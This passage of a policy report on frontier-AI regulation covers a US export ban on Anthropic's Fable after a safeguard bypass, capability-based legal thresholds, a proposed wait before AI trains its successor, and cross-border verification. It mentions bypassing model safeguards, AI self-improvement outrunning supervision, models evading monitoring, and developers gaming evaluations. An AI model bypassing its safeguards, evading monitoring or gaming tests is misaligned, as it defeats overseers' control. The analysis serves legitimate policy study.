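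This reply is strong against the particular demonstration, because withdrawing Fable takes nothing away from an attacker if a weaker public model can do the same. It is weaker against the broader worry that a technique that defeats the safeguards on a minor task might, with some work, defeat them on a serious one. Fable's safety depended on its safeguards because it shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that CAISI's testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the argument, though most of it comes from the company itself.

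A capability benchmark could not have settled the dispute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they should get about the same score when tested without safeguards. Whether the public can safely use one of them depends on how well its filters work, and the NSA's benchmark, as the order describes it, doesn't measure that. Anthropic had tested those filters with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the launch, but it still faced a sudden ban three days later.

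### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

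Bloomberg published the text of the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. The first covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter, however, applied to people from all countries and did not explain which of these uses the models enabled. The second provision lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

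Under the regulations, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's parameters would probably be a release. Fable's customers, however, send requests and receive answers without ever seeing the parameters or the source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

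The government's best counterargument may be that access to a model gives away much of the technology if a foreign laboratory can collect enough of the model's answers to train a similar one, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The analogy is convincing as a reading of the regulations but less so as a description of the risk, because distillation can be far cheaper than training the original model.

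Rozenshtein, who found the legal basis at least plausible, also suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a cyberattack tool. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models, not particular outputs. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

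The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their outputs are informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects from government bans. It is unclear how the case ended. The department lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed, so a court may never have had to decide the question, and the government could make the same argument against another company.

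Any permanent system also faces a constitutional difficulty. When a government requires a licence for speech, courts generally expect clear standards, a prompt decision and a chance of judicial review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but recommends building these protections into a licensing system anyway. A classified threshold would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards.

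### The response abroad

Foreign developers quickly presented the shutdown as a reason to avoid American models. On 13 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as a way to get frontier capability without the risk of export controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present all three as responses to the American order.

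The order can explain the advertising better than it can explain the models themselves. Leading models take a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 must have been almost ready when the Commerce Department sent its letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models had risen to about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That growth began in late 2024, long before the order. The shutdown added a concrete example of an American model becoming unavailable within hours.

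Allied governments had the same experience. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. It argues that excluding foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders weakens the shared response to a crisis. This kind of restriction probably does more strategic harm than a compute threshold or a revenue test, because a foreign hospital or bank can't use an American company's published figures to predict when it will lose service.

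### A licensing system without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the secret framework, the action against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system, even though the executive order disclaims one. OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after the action against Anthropic, so it had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

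"Licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 episode, in which a company waited for permission, but it fits the whole system less well because a licensing law normally tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal if they fail. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is that a president with such discretion could favour some companies and punish others. The government's history with Anthropic gives this objection weight. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that cutting ties with it had been right.

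In the statement it issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would be one such process.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity at which a flaw becomes an emergency, the notice a company receives, and the way to appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export office could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. To suspend a widely used model, the government would also need a written finding of broad and continuing harm, which congressional committees would receive within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

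The time limit would not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it and Congress could have compared the evidence with the company's reply. But requiring continuing harm may be too strict. If a bypass unlocked a powerful cyber weapon, officials would want to act before anyone used it.

### A measured line or a case-by-case judgment

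The benchmark and the export order fail in different ways, and a public capability threshold would have problems of its own.

| Question | Public capability threshold | The NSA's classified threshold | Export order on one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer predict whether it applies? | Roughly, from its own tests | Only by asking the NSA | No |
| Does it respond when safeguards fail? | Only if the rule includes them | Apparently not | Yes |
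| Can it go out of date? | Yes | Yes, without outsiders noticing | No |
| Can outsiders check for equal treatment? | Partly | No | Only if the government publishes its reasons |

A case-by-case judgment cannot go out of date, because officials consider each model and its risks directly. They can respond to a new training method, a broken filter or a danger that no benchmark includes. They can act on a small distilled model just as they can on a large one, provided they hear about it. But in June the trigger was in effect one report from an outside company, and such a system depends on who happens to find a flaw and which officials they contact.

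It also gives no advance notice. A developer that knows its model will face a review can protect the parameters, schedule tests and warn its customers. Anthropic learned that its model was covered when it received the order to shut off access. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the lack of notice even reduces safety, because the bar on foreign nationals applied to some employees who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

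Consistent treatment is also harder without a measured threshold. Officials can treat a finding as an emergency at one company and as routine at another, and observers can't tell whether the difference comes from prejudice or from the evidence. With a threshold, officials who restricted one model but not another with the same score would have to explain why.

Anthropic and several other companies have begun work on a middle option. Their draft scale rates a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Security experts already score ordinary software flaws in a similar way. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The company intends the scale to guide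 its own responses, but a government could publish a score above which it may suspend a model. Officials would still have to judge each case, though companies would know the criteria in advance.

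## Definitions that move with the most capable models

Several proposals define which models are covered by how close they come to the most capable current ones, as Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act already does. The threshold then rises as AI improves, without a legislature or agency having to change it the way it must with a fixed threshold.

Such a definition could cover models that a compute threshold misses. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that some of them advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures include every stage of training, those models are not "frontier models" under the California, New York and Illinois laws or the FRONTIER Act. A definition based on rank would include them even if their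 training compute were unknown.

### Novelty or danger

Toner and Fist, policy researchers who ran a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, noted that people use the term "frontier AI" in two ways. Some mean the models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk, a group that eventually includes models far behind the leaders. Toner and Fist considered the first definition more feasible for regulation, because nobody knows what the next models will be able to do and governments need to find out early.

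In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls on Congress to adopt a moving definition. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would write the definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. It would consult companies and update the definition regularly. The proposal leaves the choice of tests and the timetable to this process.

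CAISI is a reasonable choice, but Brundage and colleagues note that it has far fewer resources than Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. Companies would also advise on the definition that determines their own duties. Outsiders could judge whether the companies had too much influence only if CAISI published its tests and reasons, but the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

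The proposal would also base the definition on dangerous capabilities while keeping the category to a relatively small number of models, and these aims can conflict. Both can be met while only a few leading models are dangerous. If 200 models could help a novice make a biological weapon, CAISI would have to cover all 200 or leave some dangerous ones out.

### Twelve months behind

Two other definitions express the distance in time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. For their proposed audits, which would cover only closed models, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad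 set of benchmarks. They include systems because software tools can make the same model much more capable.

Small differences in wording change which models are covered. The distilled model from the discussion of the EU's rules equals the previous year's best model. Brundage and colleagues would include it because it is exactly a year behind, but the Forum would not because it doesn't outperform last year's best model. The Forum also ignores unreleased models when setting the line, which makes the comparison easier for outsiders, who can't test them.

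A fixed delay makes a moving threshold predictable. If the threshold is the best score from a year ago, today's best score will be the threshold in a year, and a developer planning a model can look it up. Under Article 3(64), a developer has to guess both how good its competitors' models will be and how close to them its own model must come to meet the definition.

Under both definitions, the threshold rises without a regulator's decision one year after the release of each record-setting model, so it could rise several times a year at the present pace. A regulator could instead publish a new threshold every January, which would be simpler for companies, but the threshold would be slightly out of date by December. Someone would still have to choose the benchmarks. The Forum's definition mentions only "a range" of them, so a company could pick benchmarks on which its model does not stand out.

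Another weakness, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, is that the number of systems that qualify depends on the pace of progress. When progress speeds up, the line falls further behind the leaders and more systems qualify. When it slows, last year's best models are almost as good as today's, so the line sits just below the leaders and very few qualify. But after several years of little progress, slower companies might catch up, and dozens of nearly equal models might all count as "frontier" models.

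### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A regulator applying any of these definitions needs a way to rank models that were tested on different benchmarks. A simple average of scores would favour models tested on easy ones. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It adapts item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams.

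The index assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as a share of full marks, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. By the same formula, a model at 174 would score about 91% and more than 99%. ARC-AGI scores therefore differ widely among models near 145 but hardly at all among the best models of late 2026.

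Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' benchmark results. If the same models took both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch AI can use their results to estimate how much harder the new one is. The calculation doesn't use a model's compute, release date or developer. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a score and a range that has a 90% probability of containing its capability.

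### A model that drops out

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a threshold set one year behind the best score would be near 160.

A model scoring 165 is about eight months behind the leader, so a law using this line would cover it. If the trend continues, the line will pass 165 after just over four months, and the law will no longer cover the model. By November 2027 the line will be near 174. The model will be no less dangerous by then, and if it could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026, it will still be able to.

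A fixed capability threshold at 160 would keep the model covered. The table compares the two rules, assuming the best score rises to 188 by November 2027.

| Model | One-year line, November 2026 (160) | One-year line, November 2027 (174) | Fixed line at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 165, released in 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Covered in both years |
| Scores 174, the leader in 2026 | Covered | Just covered | Covered in both years |
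| Scores 170, distilled cheaply in 2027 | Does not exist yet | Not covered | Covered from its release |
| Scores 180, released in 2027 | Does not exist yet | Covered | Covered from its release |

Distilled models are the most worrying case. Anson Ho's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold in a year. A one-year cutoff would therefore end regulation of an ability just as it became cheap enough for many more developers to reproduce.

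The fixed line has the opposite problem, because by November 2028 the leading models would be near 202 on the same trend and the line would still cover models three years behind them. The Center for Data Innovation calls such over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. That objection is fair if 160 was only a rough proxy for danger, but much weaker if tests have shown that models above 160 can do something dangerous, because the arrival of better models doesn't make the older ones safer.

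The case for a moving line is that the newest models are the least understood. Brundage and colleagues also expect that lessons from auditing them will help with weaker models that later develop similar risks. This is a good reason to concentrate testing, reporting and audits on the most capable models, but it doesn't justify ending a developer's duty to block dangerous requests or protect a model's parameters from theft once newer models overtake it. A law could use the moving line to decide which models a developer must examine, and a fixed level of danger to decide which ones must keep their safeguards.

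The length of the delay also determines which competitors are included. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Dario Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Based on the trend, a model six months behind would score about 167 and one a year behind 160. A one-year delay would therefore include most of the leading Chinese models, while a six-month delay would leave out many of them.

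A developer just above a moving line can also avoid the requirements by waiting for the line to rise. If releasing the 165 model would trigger an expensive audit, its developer could wait five months and release it without one. A leading company would lose too much business by waiting, but a company that gives its models away might not mind.

### Narrow models and disputed scores

A general index can miss a model that is dangerous in one field. A model trained mostly on biology might score 140 overall, 20 points below the threshold, but design toxins better than any of the leading models. A model that only designs proteins would have no score, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%.

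Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's definition also allows tests for high-risk capabilities, but it still applies only to general-purpose models. Toner and Fist doubted that one regulatory structure could handle both general models and future versions of specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. For a single field, a fixed level of danger also makes more sense than a comparison with the best model, because a model that designs toxins can still be dangerous when it is a year behind the best one.

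Even among general models, a single score hides differences in skill. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the scale into four skills, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are very hard for AI models. Legislators who used four scores would have to decide whether to cover any model that leads in one skill or only those that do well in all four.

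Public benchmarks are also easy to game, and when the line moves, one company's gaming affects others. Suppose the leading developer trains its model on material resembling the tests and gains five points without making the model more useful. A year later the line is five points too high, so competitors' models drop out of the definition about four months early. A company near the line may instead want its model to score badly. Secret tests would make both kinds of gaming harder, but companies could no longer look up next year's line.

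*General capability* argues that the size of an index point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a 15-point gain at one level may not be the same improvement as one at another. It adds that people design benchmarks around the models they want to test. A one-year delay largely avoids the first objection, because it only requires knowing whether a model beats last year's best. The objection would still apply to a rule that required a model to be ten points better than another.

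Different versions of an index may also give different scores. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of additional, mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A company might fall below 160 on one version and above it on the other. Epoch AI also recalculates the public index as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can drop from 161 to 159.

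A law would therefore have to name one version, fix the date of the calculation and decide how to treat a model whose probable range includes the threshold. It would also need someone to test less prominent models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the institute tests frontier models first and covers smaller ones less consistently, so a start-up's distilled model might have no score even if it belongs above the threshold.

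### A wait before AI builds the next AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes restricting how companies use a model internally based on how it compares with other models. The restriction is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI too fast for people to supervise. Amodei's outline for a federal law would require a company with a "significantly more capable" frontier model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

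Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for each of its new models that "advances the frontier of capabilities". It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait may grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

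Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks to that process, while six 90-day waits would add almost a year and a half.

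The outline doesn't appear to specify how much better a model must be to count as "significantly more capable." Suppose the law required a gain of five ECI points, or about four months of progress on the trend. Fable 5.2 scored 174, exactly five points above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If each score were uncertain by three points in either direction, and the errors were independent, the gap would be uncertain by about four points, so the true gain could be anywhere from one to nine points.

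The choice of comparison matters just as much. If the law compared each model with the best one from any company, a developer that jumped from 150 to 170 could use its new model immediately, even though its research might speed up greatly. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, the company could improve in steps of three points without ever waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole, because small steps would add up.

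Public indexes would also miss the unreleased models that matter most. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has disclosed results for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. A company can use such a model in its research long before any outsider scores it, so regulators would have to rely on the company's figures or on evaluators working inside the company, which Amodei also proposes.

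### Could prediction errors replace test scores?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), recommends an earlier measurement, comparing models by how well they predict text after pre-training. Developers call the average prediction error "loss", and perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models better.

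Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who considers loss a better measure than compute alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers a model's loss even if it uses no more FLOP. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that includes reasoning training.

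*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures comparing models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

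In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that ECI scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

Companies would also have to measure error in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This spreads the total error over more tokens, so the error per token looks smaller even if the model predicts the text no better. Measuring the error per character on an agreed set of texts would largely fix this, but not the problem with reinforcement learning.

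Kaplan recommends tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The effect on research is closest to the danger Amodei's wait is meant to address, but it is very hard to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed.

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by applying the wait to every new model a frontier company trains, even if it is not much stronger. With a 90-day wait, the company's research would always use models at least three months old, a period in which the trend rises about 3.5 ECI points. For a 14-day wait, the figure would be about half a point. The broader rule would delay some harmless updates, and the law would still have to define when a modified model counts as new. But nobody would have to prove that a model was "significantly" better before the wait began.

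## Checking and enforcing each trigger across borders

A regulator can order a company in its own country to hand over training logs, accounts or a copy of a model. To investigate a developer abroad, it has to rely on what it can buy, download, photograph or estimate. It can do little about even a well-founded suspicion if the developer has no office, customers or money in the regulator's country. The table compares six triggers, assuming that neither the foreign developer nor its home government cooperates.

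| Trigger | Who holds the facts | What a foreign government can see | What a false report might look like | Whom it could penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents chips | Chip sales, large data centres, the size of a published model | A stage of training left out of the total | The developer's local business, or suppliers of chips and cloud services |
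| Revenue | The developer, its auditors and its home tax office | Published accounts, sales in the government's own market | Sales moved to a company that does not count as an affiliate | The developer's local business |
| Spending | The developer and its suppliers | Published accounts, funding rounds | Research recorded as customer service | The developer's local business |
| Users | The developer and every company that hosts the model | Estimates from app stores, web traffic and surveys | Visitors without accounts left out | The developer's local business, app stores and local hosts |
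| Tested capability | Anyone who can run the model | Everything for an open-weight model, only answers for a hosted one, nothing for an internal one | Weak elicitation, or a weaker version given to testers | The developer's local business and local hosts |
| Designation | The authority that decides | Its own evidence | Selected documents sent to the authority | The designated company, if it does business locally |

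Training compute leaves physical traces, but they do not give an exact figure. If a developer reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 1.5 × 10^26, an outside estimate with Epoch AI's average error, a factor of 2.2, could not prove the report false.

Revenue and spending are easiest to check for publicly listed companies. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so anyone can read their sales and research costs. Private companies publish much less, and a large group such as Alibaba need not disclose what it spends on one family of models. Outsiders can still sometimes rule out that a company has crossed a spending threshold. For example, a laboratory that has earned, borrowed and raised a total of $600 million cannot have spent $1 billion on AI.

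User triggers are easier to check across borders because the laws that set them count people in their own territory, where much of the evidence is also found. California's revenue threshold, by contrast, depends on worldwide sales. A government can survey its residents or ask local app stores for figures, but these methods count a product's users and provide little information about which model they are using.

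Tested capability can be the easiest trigger to check or the hardest, depending on how the developer releases the model. Testers who have the parameters can repeat any experiment and train the model to stop refusing requests. If they can only send requests to a hosted model, the company might recognise their accounts or give them a different version. They cannot test a model that the company uses only internally.

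An authority can designate a model without an exact figure by combining information from chip purchases, leaked documents and test results. This helps when evidence is poor, but another government has little reason to accept the designation unless it can see the reasoning behind it.

None of the triggers solves the problem of punishing foreign developers. The EU can fine a foreign developer or exclude its products from the market, but in practice it can collect a fine only if the company has property or business within its reach. A laboratory that sells nothing abroad loses little from either penalty.

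### Counting chips in another country

Research on checking a foreign developer's claims mostly starts with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could locate a country's AI chips and set aside any, such as the chip in a personal computer, that could not support a large training run. They would then check that nobody was using the remaining chips for a prohibited run.

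In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains that chips are promising to track because many steps in making advanced ones depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, records of each change of owner, and random audits.

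Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip did not answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was computing, so the developer could keep its methods secret. The test works only on chips the auditor knows about, so the registry is essential.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But many of the technologies do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break them. The methods also need safeguards against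 abuse, because a system that monitors every large computer could give whoever controls it a great deal of power.

These methods work best for enormous runs. Assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and the chip speed and 30% utilisation in *Thomson*, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 19,000 chips and 38 megawatts. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,900 chips and 4 megawatts. Belfield considered runs of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, in data centres that draw 5 gigawatts. Satellite images would almost certainly show a site that large, but they could not distinguish a 4-megawatt training run from a data centre's ordinary work.

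Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the proposal. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that algorithms are already getting better. Reasoning training is also hard to detect, because much of its compute goes into generating practice answers, and chips doing that look a lot like chips serving customers. An inspector might correctly report that a data centre was running a finished model and still miss that the model was improving.

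Withholding chips could also serve as a penalty. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would check national AI rules, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. This would give the agency influence over governments that no foreign court could fine. The penalty would work less well on a country that makes its own chips. China's October draft export controls include technology for designing AI chips and connecting them in large clusters, so China probably does not expect to depend on imports forever.

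### Getting the same test result twice

Governments can test a model's capabilities without sending an inspector to a foreign data centre, but if they act on each other's tests, they have to get similar results. National AI safety and security institutes have held three joint exercises to work on this.

The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint testing exercise in November 2024, a proof of concept described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that even small differences in method could change the results.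 The institutes were using the same model and trying to agree, so a developer and a suspicious foreign government would probably find agreement harder.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It found that a language model could do a first round of grading, but people still had to check its decisions. Grading matters for a legal threshold because two countries could grade identical answers differently.

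UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third such exercise, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots, since an agent may fail a task only because a tool broke or the testers stopped it too soon. The listed participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States and China are not listed, although most of the developers whose models a foreign government would want to check are based there.

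Two tests can give different results for the same model even if neither is flawed. Suppose two countries each write their own 40 tasks and impose safeguards on any model that solves at least 20. A model with a true success rate of 50% would meet the threshold in one country but not the other about half the time. If a positive result in either country counted in both, the model would meet it about 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a single test. This would also cause more false alarms for models just below the threshold, which seems acceptable if meeting it only triggers further study, but not if it bans a release.

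Countries usually avoid repeating tests through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's test reports. Governments already do this for products such as telecommunications equipment. The EU's AI Act lets testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk AI systems. The Act has no similar clause for general-purpose models, which it regulates separately, so the Commission may consider a British or American test only as evidence.

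Belfield proposes building mutual trust in stages. Institutes would run their first evaluations of frontier models, expand their network and agree on common safeguards at international summits. An international agency could later monitor whether countries followed the safeguards, and then try out inspections of data centres. Starting with shared tests makes sense, because countries can compare results long before they are willing to admit foreign inspectors. The NSA's classified benchmark could not be used in this system unless the NSA showed other governments the tasks.

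### What proposed treaties count

Most detailed treaty proposals use compute as the trigger, even though the concern behind them is what models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that rules would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but calls this "currently intractable" because the dangers are so poorly understood. It therefore proposes checking whether chips are being used for large training runs. Belfield also considers capability the more direct trigger but chooses compute because governments often learn too late what a model can do.

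The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 shows how strict a compute limit becomes when it is the only trigger. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The largest model in *Thomson* would be in the monitored range. MIRI set the limit far below the compute used to train the leading models so that it would stay safe for longer. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because that research would let developers do more within the limit.

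That second restriction is much harder to verify than the first. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect a few researchers improving a training method with a whiteboard and some small experiments. The draft is consistent in including both restrictions, because a compute limit without controls on research would slowly lose its effect. A treaty based on compute would therefore eventually have to monitor people and ideas as well as machines.

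Calls for "red lines" begin with the outcomes governments want to prevent. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Its supporters argued that all leading developers should be held to shared thresholds and that governments could build on promises companies had already made. With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

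A red line is easier to justify to the public than a limit on training operations, and a more efficient training method doesn't make it obsolete. It also gives rival governments a shared reason to sign an agreement, since none of them gains from a system that nobody controls. But an inspector would have to test the model, and a country that had crossed a red line in a secret laboratory would be unlikely to provide a copy. Some red lines also concern how people use AI, for instance to control nuclear weapons, and a capability test wouldn't detect violations of those.

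Compute therefore dominates the treaty drafts mostly because it is easier to check, as its supporters largely admit. This reason is convincing for the largest projects, whose buildings and power lines are difficult to hide, but much less so at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would take only about 190 of the same chips, so inspectors would need to find clusters the size of a small company's server room.

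### China's controls on exports

China's October 2026 draft uses compute, size and rank together for a different purpose, which is to control technology that leaves the country. The notice from the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The public could comment until 15 November, and the final list does not appear to have taken effect.

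According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

The parameter count is the easiest of the three to check because people in other countries can read it from a published model, but it is a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, yet Rong places it in the world's top ten. The ranking test covers such models, but it is unclear which ranking would count, and a model could drop out of the top ten the week a competitor releases a better one.

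The draft has separate categories based on data and use. Providers could not export a model trained on China's "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. Outsiders have almost no way to check which data category a model falls into, because a finished model does not include a record of its training data.

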